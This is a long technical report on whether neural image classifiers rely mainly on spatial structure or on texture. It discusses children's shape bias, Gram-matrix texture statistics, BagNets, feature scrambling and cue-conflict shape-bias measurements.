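# Whether spatial structure rather than texture carries most of an image's meaning for neural networks

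## The claim and what its words mean

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and names what it shows. Since the early 2010s the best classifiers have been neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Nobody tells such a network what to look at in a photograph of a cat. It could use the animal's outline, the positions of its ears and legs, its fur, its colour or the sofa underneath, and any of these might be enough to get the label right.

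Some researchers hold that an image's meaning lies mainly in its spatial structure, that is, its contours and the arrangement of its parts, and less in surface pattern and colour. This is easy to believe for people, since a line drawing of a cat has neither fur nor colour and still looks like a cat. It is much less obvious for neural networks, and from 2018 onwards several groups reported that networks rely largely on texture. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to people using "structure", "texture" and "meaning" for different things.

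### From pixels to a class

To a network, a picture is a grid of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so 150,528 numbers in all. The classifier turns these into one score for each class on a fixed list. Peng, Zheng and Zhang (2018), in *Structure-Preserving Transformation*, use the standard notation: $f(x)$ is the set of class probabilities that network $f$ computes for image $x$, and the network's answer is

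$$C(x) = \arg\max_k \, [f(x)]_k$$

or in words, the class with the highest probability. A plain classifier of this kind has no way to answer "none of these". If its list holds only cats and elephants, a teapot comes out as one or the other.

Most of the networks in this debate were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, some as specific as "Indian elephant" and "African elephant". Training adjusts a network's weights so that the right class gets the highest score on as many photographs as possible, and it does not favour any particular way of identifying the class.

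Networks differ in how they combine information from different parts of an image. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, each responding to a small pattern, such as an edge or a patch of stripes, wherever it appears. Later layers combine these responses over wider and wider areas. Many designs, including the 50-layer ResNet-50, average the last layer's responses over all positions before scoring the classes, which can discard much of the information about where things were. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, 16 pixels across in the version known as ViT-B/16, and lets each patch use information from all the others, starting in the first layer. This makes it easier for the network to use the arrangement of distant parts but doesn't force it to.

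A vision-language model learns from pictures together with text. CLIP, one of the best-known models of this type, was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, according to Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, 2022). It classifies a picture by choosing the best fit from several written descriptions. Newer vision-language models answer questions about an image in ordinary sentences.

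### Texture, shape, layout and colour

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) treat colour as chromatic information that is independent of layout and texture. Converting a picture to greyscale removes it.

Texture is a pattern whose local statistics repeat across a region, so exact positions matter little. Gravel, for example, is still gravel if you rearrange the pebbles. Local shape means contours and part-sized forms visible within a small region, such as the curve of an ear or the corner of a table. Global shape means an object's overall outline and the arrangement of its parts. Spatial layout is only the arrangement, meaning what is above, beside or inside what, whether the items are parts of one object or separate objects in a scene. "Spatial structure" is the general term for all the information that comes from where things are.

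Texture also depends on spatial arrangement at a fine enough scale, so scrambling every pixel in a picture of gravel destroys the texture too. The distinction between texture and structure is therefore partly one of scale, and each experimenter has to decide where to draw the line. Burgert and colleagues cut an image into a grid and shuffle the pieces. They count a 3-by-3 grid as destroying global shape and a 6-by-6 grid as destroying local shape. They also define texture a little more broadly than repetition, including fine surface detail of any sort.

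A few objects can count as either structure or texture, depending on how the terms are defined. Honeycomb, an ImageNet class, is one example. It is texture by the definition above, because a sheet of comb has no typical outline and swapping its cells changes nothing. But every cell is a hexagon, which is a local shape. The same pixels can therefore be used to argue that structure carries the meaning, by pointing to the hexagons, or that texture does, by pointing to the repetition.

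A zebra's outline is close to a horse's, so global shape narrows the image down to a horse-like animal, and the stripes distinguish it as a zebra. Stripes are texture because one patch of flank is interchangeable with another, although their change of direction between the body and the legs is layout. Whether the outline is enough to identify a zebra therefore depends on the other classes in the list, and it may well be enough if none of them is a horse.

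We recognize a clock by its ring of numerals and the hands in the middle, and almost none of that is texture in the sense of a repeating pattern. Yet Burgert and colleagues reproduce a picture from a widely used test set that combines the shape of an airplane with the "texture" of a clock. That surface presumably looks clock-like because it contains fragments of dial, which are local shapes. Burgert and colleagues also criticize the test set more generally because its texture cues also contain colour and pieces of contour.

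Whether a pattern counts as texture or shape depends on its size relative to the field of view. At arm's length, elephant skin fills the view with grey wrinkles and no outline, so it is texture. From closer up, a single crease becomes a contour, which is local shape. From far enough away, the elephant's outline is visible. Two experiments that cut images into pieces of different sizes can therefore reach opposite conclusions about "texture" and both be right.

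### Four things the claim can mean

Much of the work that appeals to an image's "meaning" concerns adversarial images, which are made so that a network misclassifies them while people still see the original class. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) write $\Omega$ for the human visual system and $F$ for the network. An altered image $x^*$ keeps the meaning of the original $x$ if $\Omega(x^*) = \Omega(x)$, and it fools the network if $F(x^*) \neq F(x)$. Meaning here is the class label a person gives the image. This definition leaves out relations between objects, such as who is chasing whom, but it can be measured.

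"Structure carries the meaning" can be four different claims. Structure may be sufficient, so that the class is still identifiable without texture and colour. It may outweigh texture when the two conflict, so that an image with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin is classified as "cat". It may be necessary, so that the answers go wrong when the structure is broken up and everything else is left in place. Or it may determine what people see, whatever any network does.

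Each of the claims about networks has its own kind of test. To test whether shape is sufficient, researchers measure accuracy on images such as silhouettes and line drawings. To test which cue a network follows, they use cue-conflict images, in which two cues indicate different classes, and report shape bias, which is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. To test whether a network needs a cue, they measure reliance, which is the fall in accuracy when that cue is weakened or removed. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports separate tests of all three kinds on nine versions of a 34-layer convolutional network. Separate tests are sensible because a result on one claim doesn't settle the others.

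To see why, suppose a network has two classes, cat and elephant, and scores each by adding up points. A class gets 2 points for a matching outline and 3 for a matching surface texture.

| Image | Cat | Elephant | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a cat | 5 | 0 | cat |
| Cat silhouette with a blank surface | 2 | 0 | cat |
| Cat outline with elephant skin | 2 | 3 | elephant |
| Cat photograph, cut up and shuffled | 3 | 0 | cat |

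Structure is enough for this network to recognize the animal, since it classifies the bare silhouette correctly. But the network doesn't need structure, because it also classifies the shuffled photograph correctly from the fur alone. When structure and texture conflict in the mixed image, its answer matches the texture.

Now add a rule that only a score of 4 or more counts as an answer. The silhouette fails and so does the shuffled fur. Structure has become necessary and has stopped being sufficient, although the points are exactly as before. Such rules exist in practice: Burgert and colleagues accept a prediction as correct only if its probability is above 0.5. (In their case it mattered little, since taking the top-scoring class instead gave nearly identical results.)

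Real networks don't add points this neatly, but Burgert and colleagues argue that the same gap exists in them. When two cues conflict, a network may follow one because it is more conspicuous in the test image, even if that cue doesn't predict the class any better. A network may also rely heavily on one cue in ordinary photographs, yet follow the other whenever the two conflict.

The table doesn't include the claim about people. Someone looking at a cat outline filled with elephant skin may well see a cat, but that would be a fact about human vision and wouldn't change the network's 2 and 3.

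### Where the claim comes from

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2019) state the claim broadly in *Structure Matters*. They assume that an image's meaning is "mainly derived from its spatial structures", without saying who derives it, and use this assumption to build an attack that changes pixels of similar value by the same amount. A year earlier, Peng and colleagues had made a narrower claim about humans, who they said recognise objects mainly from shapes and structure patterns, with colour and brightness as a supplement.

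For the broad version they cite only a 1988 article by the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones, "The importance of shape in early lexical learning". The study used solid objects on a table to test how young children extend new words.

The participants were two- and three-year-olds, with adults for comparison. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes the procedure for a three-year-old. The researcher puts down a blue wooden U, about two inches across, and says, "This is a dax." The researcher then presents seven more toys. Some have the same shape but are larger or smaller, some are cloth or sponge instead of wood, and some match the original in size and material but have a different shape. The researcher either picks up one toy and asks whether it is a dax, or holds up two and asks which one is. Both the word and the object were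 new to all participants, so they could not answer from prior knowledge.

Children and adults extended the word for the first object to others of the same shape, even when the objects differed in size or material. Psychologists call this the shape bias. Children who only had to pick something that went with the first object, without a word to extend, showed no such preference.

In *Reproducibility and a unifying explanation*, Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues conclude that the effect is robust after thirty years of further studies, though they acknowledge that the early experiments' samples, effect sizes and statistical power would not meet today's standards. Linda Smith is a co-author, so both judgments come partly from the original team. The bias is more closely related to a child's vocabulary than to age, and toddlers who are trained to learn it early go on to learn nouns faster.

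The shape bias has limits. It applies to count nouns for solid things. When English-speaking children hear a non-solid substance called "some dax", they extend the word by material instead. *Perception, ontology, and word meaning* (Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1992) describes experiments by Landau's group in which three-year-olds extended a noun by shape but an adjective by colour or texture. If an object has eyes or shoes, which make it look alive, three-year-olds extend its name to objects that match it in texture as well as shape.

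Researchers also disagree about what causes children's shape bias. In *How Specific is the Shape Bias?*, three-year-olds chose by shape when asked for an object of the same kind, with no new name involved. This suggests that the bias reflects children's beliefs about what kinds of things there are, and not only a habit they pick up with words.

Kucker and colleagues describe attention to shape as a first best guess about a new category. Familiar things can be recognised in more ways. People can identify a dog from its silhouette, but also from a paw sticking out from under a blanket. Around their first birthday, children rely on distinctive parts such as a duck's bill or a cat's whiskers, and they grasp whole three-dimensional shapes closer to age two. So even among people, there is good evidence that they favour shape over other features when extending a new noun to a solid object, but much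 weaker evidence that they need global shape for recognition in general.

The 1988 study gives even weaker support for the claim about colour. Van der Zee, Zulch and Mills rebuilt its test in detail in *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)* (2012), and they list shape, size and texture, but not colour, as the properties that varied. Hosseini and Poovendran correctly cite the 1988 study in their introduction for shape over size or texture, but in their method section they cite it for shape "rather than color". They need the second version because their attack works by shifting colours. Peng and colleagues also cite Hosseini and Poovendran's paper and may have taken the reference to the 1988 study from it, though this is a guess.

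The 1988 study didn't test networks, and there are good reasons not to assume that its result applies to them. For example, van der Zee and colleagues taught a Border Collie named Gable the word "dax" for a similar object, made of foam and cloth to prevent choking. After ten minutes of practice, Gable went by size, choosing the dax-sized object over a larger one in all ten trials. After 39 days with the object, Gable tended to go by texture. One dog is a very small sample, but Gable could attach names to dozens of objects and didn't show the children's shape bias on nearly the same test, so the preference for shape depends on the learner and can't be inferred from the objects.

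It also depends on what the learner has been taught. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) describes an earlier experiment in which 17-month-olds learned four new names over seven weeks of play sessions. Objects with the same name always had the same shape but varied in colour and material, and by the end the toddlers had a shape bias. The paper trains small neural networks in the same way, and Tartaglini and colleagues report that these networks could also acquire a shape bias from very few examples. But the labels in both experiments were deliberately arranged by shape. ImageNet's labels were not, and they include classes with a distinctive texture, such as honeycomb.

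Tartaglini and colleagues gave networks a test close to the children's. They used sets of three pictures: a reference object, a second object with the same shape, and a third with the same texture. They ran each picture through a network as far as the layer just before the class scores, and recorded which of the two candidates had internal values closer to those of the reference. In conditions like the children's, the same-shape object was the closer one more often. This shape bias was weaker for novel objects than for familiar ones, and stronger in trained networks than in untrained ones. The results are evidence about networks, which the 1988 study could not provide, but they concern similarity inside the network, one step before the scores that decide whether the answer is "cat" or "elephant".

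## Recognising images from texture alone

The imaginary network in the table above still classified a photograph as "cat" after its pieces were shuffled. Two experiments from Tübingen came close to this with real networks and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, recovered an image's class from statistics that contain no positions. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier that scores each small window of an image separately and adds up the scores, regardless of where the windows were. These results are strong evidence that ImageNet can be solved mostly without layout, but much weaker evidence that ordinary networks solve it that way.

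### Texture as a set of statistics

Defining texture as a pattern whose local statistics repeat leaves open which statistics to use. In 1962 the vision scientist Béla Julesz proposed counting combinations of pixel values. He predicted that people would see the same texture in two images if each combination of N pixel values was equally common in both. Gatys and colleagues kept this idea but replaced the pixels with the features that a trained network computes.

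They used VGG-19, a convolutional network with 16 convolutional layers. Write $F_{ik}$ for the response of filter $i$ at position $k$ in one of its layers. The layer's Gram matrix has one entry for each pair of filters:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

An entry is large if the two filters respond strongly at the same positions. Which positions those are doesn't matter, because the sum runs over all of them.

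For example, take a layer with only two filters, one for stripes and one for brown, and only three positions.

| Filter | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stripes | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2. Brown | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The entries are

$$G_{11} = 1^2 + 2^2 + 0^2 = 5, \quad G_{22} = 3^2 + 0^2 + 1^2 = 10, \quad G_{12} = 1 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 0 + 0 \cdot 1 = 3$$

If we move the right-hand column to the front, the stripes row becomes 0, 1, 2 and the brown row becomes 1, 3, 0. The sums contain the same terms in a different order, so the entries are still 5, 10 and 3, as they would be for any shuffle of the columns. But if we return to the original order and shuffle only the brown row, to 0, 3, 1, leaving the stripes row at 1, 2, 0, then $G_{12}$ becomes 6. The Gram matrix therefore records which features occur together but not where they occur.

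"Position" here means a position in the layer, not a pixel. Each response depends on a region of the image and can change with the arrangement inside that region. In VGG-19, the region is 3 pixels wide in the first layer. Based on the network's 3-by-3 filters and 2-by-2 pooling steps, it grows to 124 pixels at the fourth pooling layer and 268 at the fifth, wider than the 224-pixel image.

Gatys and colleagues tested how well these matrices describe a texture by generating new images from them. They started with random noise and adjusted its pixels step by step to shrink the squared difference between its Gram matrices in several layers and those of a real texture. When they matched all layers up to the fourth pooling layer, the results for natural textures were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Matching the first layer alone produced little more than noise. The method had trouble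 with very regular patterns such as brick walls, and it failed completely when the network's weights were random, so the method depends on what the network has learned.

The full set of matrices contains about 852,000 numbers, several times more than a 224-pixel colour image. Gatys and colleagues compressed it to about 10,000 numbers with little loss of quality, which suggests that it does not simply store the picture. When they applied the method to an ordinary photograph instead of a texture, the output kept local pieces of the scene but lost their overall arrangement. Matching more layers made the pieces larger.

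The generated images keep a little information about position. Some source images had a yellow box near the bottom left corner, and the box appeared near the same corner in the generated versions. The network pads the edges of an image with zeros, and some of its features respond only near those edges.

Texture in this sense overlaps only partly with texture as people describe it. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026), de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues took 5,640 photographs that people had labelled with 47 texture words, such as "striped" and "woven". They computed Gram matrices with 12 convolutional networks and used them to cluster the images into 47 groups. An image's group supplied at most about 2.7 of the 5.5 bits needed to identify its label, though a trained classifier would probably recover more. In a later experiment, described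 in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026), de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues asked 51 people to pick the odd one out of three textures. The internal values of three vision transformers predicted people's performance better than those of VGG-19 did.

Gram matrices also became the basis of style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another. Researchers later used style transfer to make cue-conflict images.

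### Reading the class from a Gram matrix

Gatys and colleagues then asked how much a Gram matrix reveals about the object in a photograph. They computed the matrices for the ImageNet training images and trained a linear classifier on each layer's matrices to predict the image's class. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the classifier's five highest-scoring classes.

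Accuracy rose from layer to layer, reaching 87.7% with the Gram matrix of the last pooling layer, compared with 88.6% for the full VGG-19 network. Gatys and colleagues argue that this is expected because the task is to name the object regardless of its location.

This result is weaker evidence against the importance of layout than it seems. Each response in the last pooling layer can depend on the entire image. A feature there could in principle respond only to a whole dog, with the head at one end and the tail at the other, and the Gram matrix would record it. So even though the class can be read without the features' positions, the features themselves may already encode the image's layout. The result also doesn't show that VGG-19 itself classifies images this way, since the linear classifier was new and VGG-19's own final layers also receive the features' positions.

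### BagNets

Brendel and Bethge removed the first of these problems by limiting how much of the image each feature can depend on. Their networks, called BagNets, revive an older method, bag of features, which is modelled on counting the words in a document while ignoring their order. A BagNet classifies an image in three steps.

1. It computes 2,048 features for each small square window of the image. The windows are 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, depending on the version.
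2. It turns each window's features into a score for every class, using the same weights for all windows.
3. It averages each class's scores over all windows and converts the averages into probabilities.

In symbols, if $x_p$ is window $p$ out of $P$, $h(x_p)$ is its list of features and $w_c$ is the list of weights for class $c$, the score for that class is

$$\ell_c(x) = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c \cdot h(x_p)$$

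Swapping two windows' scores doesn't change this sum. Brendel and Bethge give the example of a picture of five unconnected wheels and nothing else. For this kind of classifier, it would contain more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3-by-3 filters replaced by 1-by-1 filters, which cannot combine neighbouring positions. Brendel explains in *bag of local features models* that running this network on a whole image is equivalent to splitting the image into patches, so nobody has to cut it up by hand.

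With 17-pixel windows, BagNets reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy, matching AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning the standard approach to image recognition. With 33-pixel windows, which each cover about 2% of the image's area, they reached 87.6%. The best bag-of-features systems before deep learning reached about 75%.

The table below uses retrained BagNets from berenslab's *BagNets v2*, which also reports top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct. The rows from 64 pixels upwards come from *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* (2022), which trained ordinary ResNet-50 networks on larger patches.

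| Window or patch width | Network | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | BagNet | 46.1% | 70.4% |
| 17 pixels | BagNet | 58.3% | 80.8% |
| 33 pixels | BagNet | 65.5% | 86.3% |
| 64 pixels | ResNet-50 | 66.5% | not given |
| 96 pixels | ResNet-50 | 72.4% | not given |
| 128 pixels | ResNet-50 | 74.7% | not given |
| 224 pixels (whole image) | ResNet-50 | 78.4% | not given |

The two groups differ in design and training, so the small gain in accuracy from 33 to 64 pixels may not mean much. Within each group, accuracy keeps rising with window size. The first row is perhaps the most surprising, because windows of 81 pixels each are enough to get nearly half the images right, while guessing would get 0.1%.

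These comparisons are now out of date. A newer training recipe brought an ordinary ResNet-50 to 80.9% top-1 and 95.4% top-5 accuracy, according to PyTorch's *how to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives*. Hugging Face's *timm documentation* lists vision transformers trained on ImageNet alone at about 83.7% and 96.5%. The right class is missing from the original 33-pixel BagNet's top five for about one image in eight, compared with about one in 28 for these transformers. Some of that gap comes from better training, which the BagNets didn't have, so larger shapes and layout don't account for all of it.

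On other tasks there may be no gap. In *This actually looks like that*, a BagNet and a ResNet-50 both reached 99% accuracy at detecting drusen, small deposits in the retina. Presumably a single deposit fits inside a window.

### What is inside a window

BagNets can use anything that fits inside a 33-pixel square window, including contours, so they do not necessarily classify by texture alone. Their design excludes only the arrangement of the windows and any shape too large to fit in one.

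Brendel and Bethge identified the windows that scored highest for each class, and many of them contain recognisable parts. The evidence for flamingos was mostly beaks, which also led to confusion with storks. The evidence for "groom" was the place where a suit meets a neck. For the tench, a large fish, it was often human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. One picture of a cleaver was classified as "Granny Smith" because it also contained pieces of cucumber with apple-like green edges. Beaks and fingers are local shapes by the definitions used here. Heatmaps of a BagNet's evidence show that most of it lies around the shapes of objects.

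In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) estimated how many of a network's features encode shape and how many encode texture. They made pairs of images with the same object outline and different textures, and other pairs with the same texture and different objects. A feature counted towards shape if its value stayed similar across the same-outline pairs, and towards texture if it stayed similar across the same-texture pairs. Out of 2,048 features, they attributed 349 to shape and 692 to texture in an ordinary ResNet-50, 284 and 825 in the 33-pixel BagNet, and 276 and 841 in the 9-pixel BagNet.

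I would not take these as literal counts of shape detectors.

The softmax that divides up the features gives every category a share even without evidence for it, and a 9-pixel window can't contain an object's outline anyway. The comparison between networks is more informative. Smaller windows shift the balance towards texture, as expected, but only modestly, and texture already outweighs shape in the ordinary network.

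### Whether ordinary networks do the same

Even if a network can solve a task using only local evidence, other networks may solve it differently. Brendel and Bethge therefore compared BagNets with ordinary networks in several ways, and found that VGG-16, a slightly smaller version of VGG-19, resembled BagNets most closely.

Brendel and Bethge first correlated the class scores of BagNets with those of VGG-16. The correlation was 0.70 for 9-pixel windows, 0.79 for 17 and 0.88 for 33. This is weak evidence, since any two networks that are usually right will tend to agree, and Brendel and Bethge treat it only as a first hint. Their finding that BagNets and ordinary networks do badly on similar classes is weak for a similar reason, since some classes are hard for any network.

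Scrambled images provide a better test. Brendel and Bethge used the Gram-matrix method to turn photographs into textures, which kept local pieces but destroyed their overall arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the images very hard to recognise. *Smooth versus Textured Surfaces* describes a similar difficulty with a different texture model. People performed at chance when they tried to identify objects from synthetic images that matched the originals in every statistic the model measures.

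The VGG-16 result shows that this network can recognise images without much of their global arrangement. But the method matches VGG-type features, so it preserves the information that such a network computes. It also doesn't work on ResNet and DenseNet, two newer designs, so there is no comparable figure for them.

Another test checks whether distant parts of an image affect the answer independently. Suppose we cover a bicycle's front wheel and note how far the "bike" score falls, then do the same for the back wheel, and then cover both. In a BagNet, the fall for both together equals the sum of the separate falls, provided that the covered areas are more than one window apart. If $\delta_i$ is the change that covers patch $i$,

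$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

Brendel and Bethge masked a grid of patches covering about a quarter of each image. They then correlated the change in a network's class score when all the patches were masked at once with the sum of the changes when each was masked alone. In a BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches independently, the two are equal if the masked patches are far enough apart. VGG-16 behaved almost like a BagNet for patches more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks behaved less like one.

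Such departures don't prove that a network uses layout. A network that added up local evidence and then applied a threshold, like the rule of 4 points in the earlier example, would fail this test without using position. Passing doesn't prove that a network ignores layout either, because a network that gave points for blue at the top of the image would use position and still pass.

Finally, Brendel and Bethge used BagNet heatmaps to choose which parts of an image to cover for other networks. After they covered the 100 highest-scoring patches of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13% of the image, the average probability a network gave its original answer was as low as 0.15 for VGG-16, 0.26 for ResNet-50 and 0.33 for DenseNet-169. Four standard methods for finding important pixels chose less damaging patches, even though they had full access to the network under test. So the regions that matter to BagNets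 also matter to ordinary networks, but this doesn't show how ordinary networks combine the evidence in those regions.

Brendel and Bethge conclude that many ImageNet networks follow "at least in part" a similar strategy. That seems about right for VGG-16, but their results suggest that relations between distant parts matter more in the deeper networks.

### Scrambling the features instead of the image

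Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) tested the inference from BagNets directly in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*. They trained base networks with windows between 11 and 227 pixels across, froze them, and added a second network that could combine the base network's features over the whole image. If layout adds nothing, the second network should barely help, and it should do equally well when the features' positions are scrambled. Scrambling features avoids cutting up the image itself, which slices through parts and creates false edges.

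The experiment used ImageNet, a set of animal photographs and more than 75,000 human sketches, which have contours but no surface texture. On the sketches, the second network improved accuracy a great deal when the base windows were small, but less when it had trained on scrambled features. On ImageNet and the animal photographs, the improvement was small, and training on scrambled features removed it.

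Farahat and colleagues also trained the second network on intact features and scrambled them only at test time. Accuracy then fell most for sketches, less for ImageNet and least for the animal photographs. The two ImageNet results are compatible because the second network had learned to use the arrangement of features, even though it could have reached nearly the same accuracy without it.

The average for ImageNet hides large differences between classes. With 11-pixel base windows, some classes kept 91% of their F1 score after scrambling and others only 5%. F1 combines the share of a class's images that the network finds with how often it is right when it names that class. Rapeseed, brain coral and zebra, which all have a distinctive surface, were among the least affected classes. Water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were among the most affected. A zebra's stripes can therefore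 be enough for a network to recognise it, but this result does not generalise to classes such as water towers.

These experiments don't show that the whole outline matters most, either. Even for sketches, widening the base network's window beyond 47 pixels (about 4% of the image's area) made little difference. Farahat and colleagues found that networks used spatial relations to build medium-sized features, such as the side view of a horse's head, but found no evidence that the networks combined these features into the shape of the whole object.

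## Setting shape against texture in one image

Gram matrices and BagNets show that local evidence is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, but they don't show which cue an ordinary network uses when several are available. Ordinary photographs can't reveal this, because a cat's outline and its fur both indicate "cat". In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Networks mostly classified these images by texture, while people mostly went by shape.

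Researchers first tried removing texture. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and edge drawings. But a network trained only on photographs may fail on a line drawing because the whole image is unfamiliar, even if it has learned the shape. Images that combine one object's shape with another's texture reduce this problem because they look more like photographs. They also introduce other problems, and researchers still disagree about how much they can conclude from the results about shape and texture.

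### How to give a cat elephant skin

The images come from style transfer, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge developed from their texture method. It takes the objects from one picture, $c$, and the texture from another, $t$. It then adjusts the pixels of a new image $x$ step by step to make this sum small:

$$L(x) = a\sum_{i,k}\big(F_{ik}(x)-F_{ik}(c)\big)^2 + b\sum_{i,j}\big(G_{ij}(x)-G_{ij}(t)\big)^2$$

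As before, $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$, and $G_{ij}$ is an entry of the Gram matrix. The first part compares the new image with the cat photograph position by position, so it preserves where things are. The second part compares Gram matrices, which contain no positions, so it adds wrinkled grey skin without fixing where each wrinkle goes. The weights $a$ and $b$ set how much each part counts.

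Geirhos and colleagues used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes. Five classes were animals (cat, dog, bear, bird and elephant) and eleven were man-made objects (car, truck, bicycle, boat, airplane, chair, clock, bottle, oven, knife and keyboard). They also collected 48 textures, three per class. Animal textures were typically close-ups of skin or fur. Bottles have no such surface, so a "bottle texture" was a picture of many bottles side by side, and textures for other man-made objects were similar. All four networks in the main test classified all the photographs and textures correctly before any were mixed.

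There are 7,680 ways to pair 160 objects with 48 textures. The experiment used 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 combinations of a shape class and a texture class. Shape and texture belong to the same class in 80 of these images and conflict in the other 1,200.

### What people and networks answered

Ten people each classified all 1,280 images in a session of about 47 minutes. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of noise, and the participant then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The noise was meant to limit feedback processing in the visual system, because the networks pass each image through their layers only once. Participants were given neutral instructions to click on the object they saw, and were told that no answer was right or wrong.

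The networks were shown the same images, and their 1,000 ImageNet classes were reduced to 16 categories. According to Tartaglini and colleagues, the probabilities for related classes, such as "Indian elephant" and "African elephant", are averaged into one score for "elephant", and classes outside the 16 categories are dropped.

If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture, then

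$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Suppose a network gives 200 shape answers, 600 texture answers and 400 answers that match neither. Its shape bias is 200 / 800, or 25%, because the calculation excludes the other 400 answers.

| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
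| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64% for the cat with elephant skin. Nearly all the rest went to the indri (a kind of lemur) and the black swan. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar texture bias in deeper, wider and more compact networks, and in one trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

Not all primates share people's strong preference for shape. Zaidi and Kar (2024), in *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, trained two macaques to tell objects apart and then showed them images from the same set. When shape and texture matched, the macaques were right 80 to 89% of the time, depending on the shape. Their accuracy fell to 14% for elephant shapes with chair textures, but it fell less for other pairings.

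### What the ratio leaves out

Shape bias doesn't measure how often a network recognises either cue. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of one network that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, and another that recognises the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%. A change in training can therefore raise the score just by making a network worse at recognising texture.

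Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations*, proposed a correction:

$$\text{corrected shape bias} = \sqrt{\text{shape bias} \times \text{shape accuracy}}$$

where shape accuracy is the share of all images for which the network gives the shape's class. The corrected score is 0.25 for the first of the two networks above and 0.80 for the second.

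An untrained AlexNet with random weights matched the shape in 5.75% of images, about what guessing among 16 classes would achieve. Yet its shape bias was 46.6%, higher than that of any trained network in the table. The correction lowers it to 0.164. None of the more than 100 trained networks exceeded 52.5% shape accuracy. Where shape bias rose, worse texture recognition contributed at least as much as better shape recognition.

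So a high shape bias is poor evidence that a network is good at recognising shapes. This objection doesn't undermine the original result, which was that all four networks gave the texture answer more often than the shape answer.

Kim and colleagues also object to cutting the list of classes from 1,000 to 16. Suppose a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third for an image with a cat's shape. Rabbit isn't one of the 16 categories, so the test records "cat", and the network gets credit for matching the shape even though "cat" was its second answer. On average over 14 convolutional networks, the top answer among all 1,000 classes matched the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. With the shortened list, the figures rose to 20% and 30%.

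This matters a lot for accuracy but much less for shape bias. For ResNet-50, Kim and colleagues list a shape bias of 19% with all classes and 22% with the shortened list. For AlexNet the figures are 20% and 26%, and for VGG-16 they are 10% and 11%. Shortening the list made these networks look slightly less biased towards texture, so it can't explain the original finding. (These figures also fit badly with the averages of 20% and 30%, which would imply a typical shape bias of about 40%. Only one of the 14 networks scores above 30%.)

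### What counts as texture in these images

Eleven of the 16 classes are man-made objects, and a picture of many bottles used as a texture still contains the shapes of individual bottles. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that even a region with uniform statistics can contain local shapes. A network that classifies an image by its "texture" as a bottle may therefore have recognised the curve of a bottleneck, which this report counts as local shape.

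Burgert and colleagues object that the textures also carry colour and pieces of contour. Nobody can therefore tell from a network's answer whether it used texture, colour or contour. A cat with elephant skin, for example, has an elephant's grey colour as well as its wrinkles.

The shape side has a similar problem. Kim and colleagues compared how well networks recognised each class from the shapes in the mixed images with how well they recognised it from edge drawings and from silhouettes. Accuracy on the mixed images correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes. This suggests that "shape" in the mixed images consists largely of contours, with little contribution from the overall outline. Accuracy on the textures also correlated somewhat with accuracy on pure shapes, as one would expect if the textures contained some shape information.

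Style transfer also doesn't control how visible each cue is. In one image, the elephant texture makes a keyboard unrecognisable, and in another, clocks hide a bear. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture of mixed images. The participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%. The networks did better on texture, with 21% right, than on shape, with 4%.

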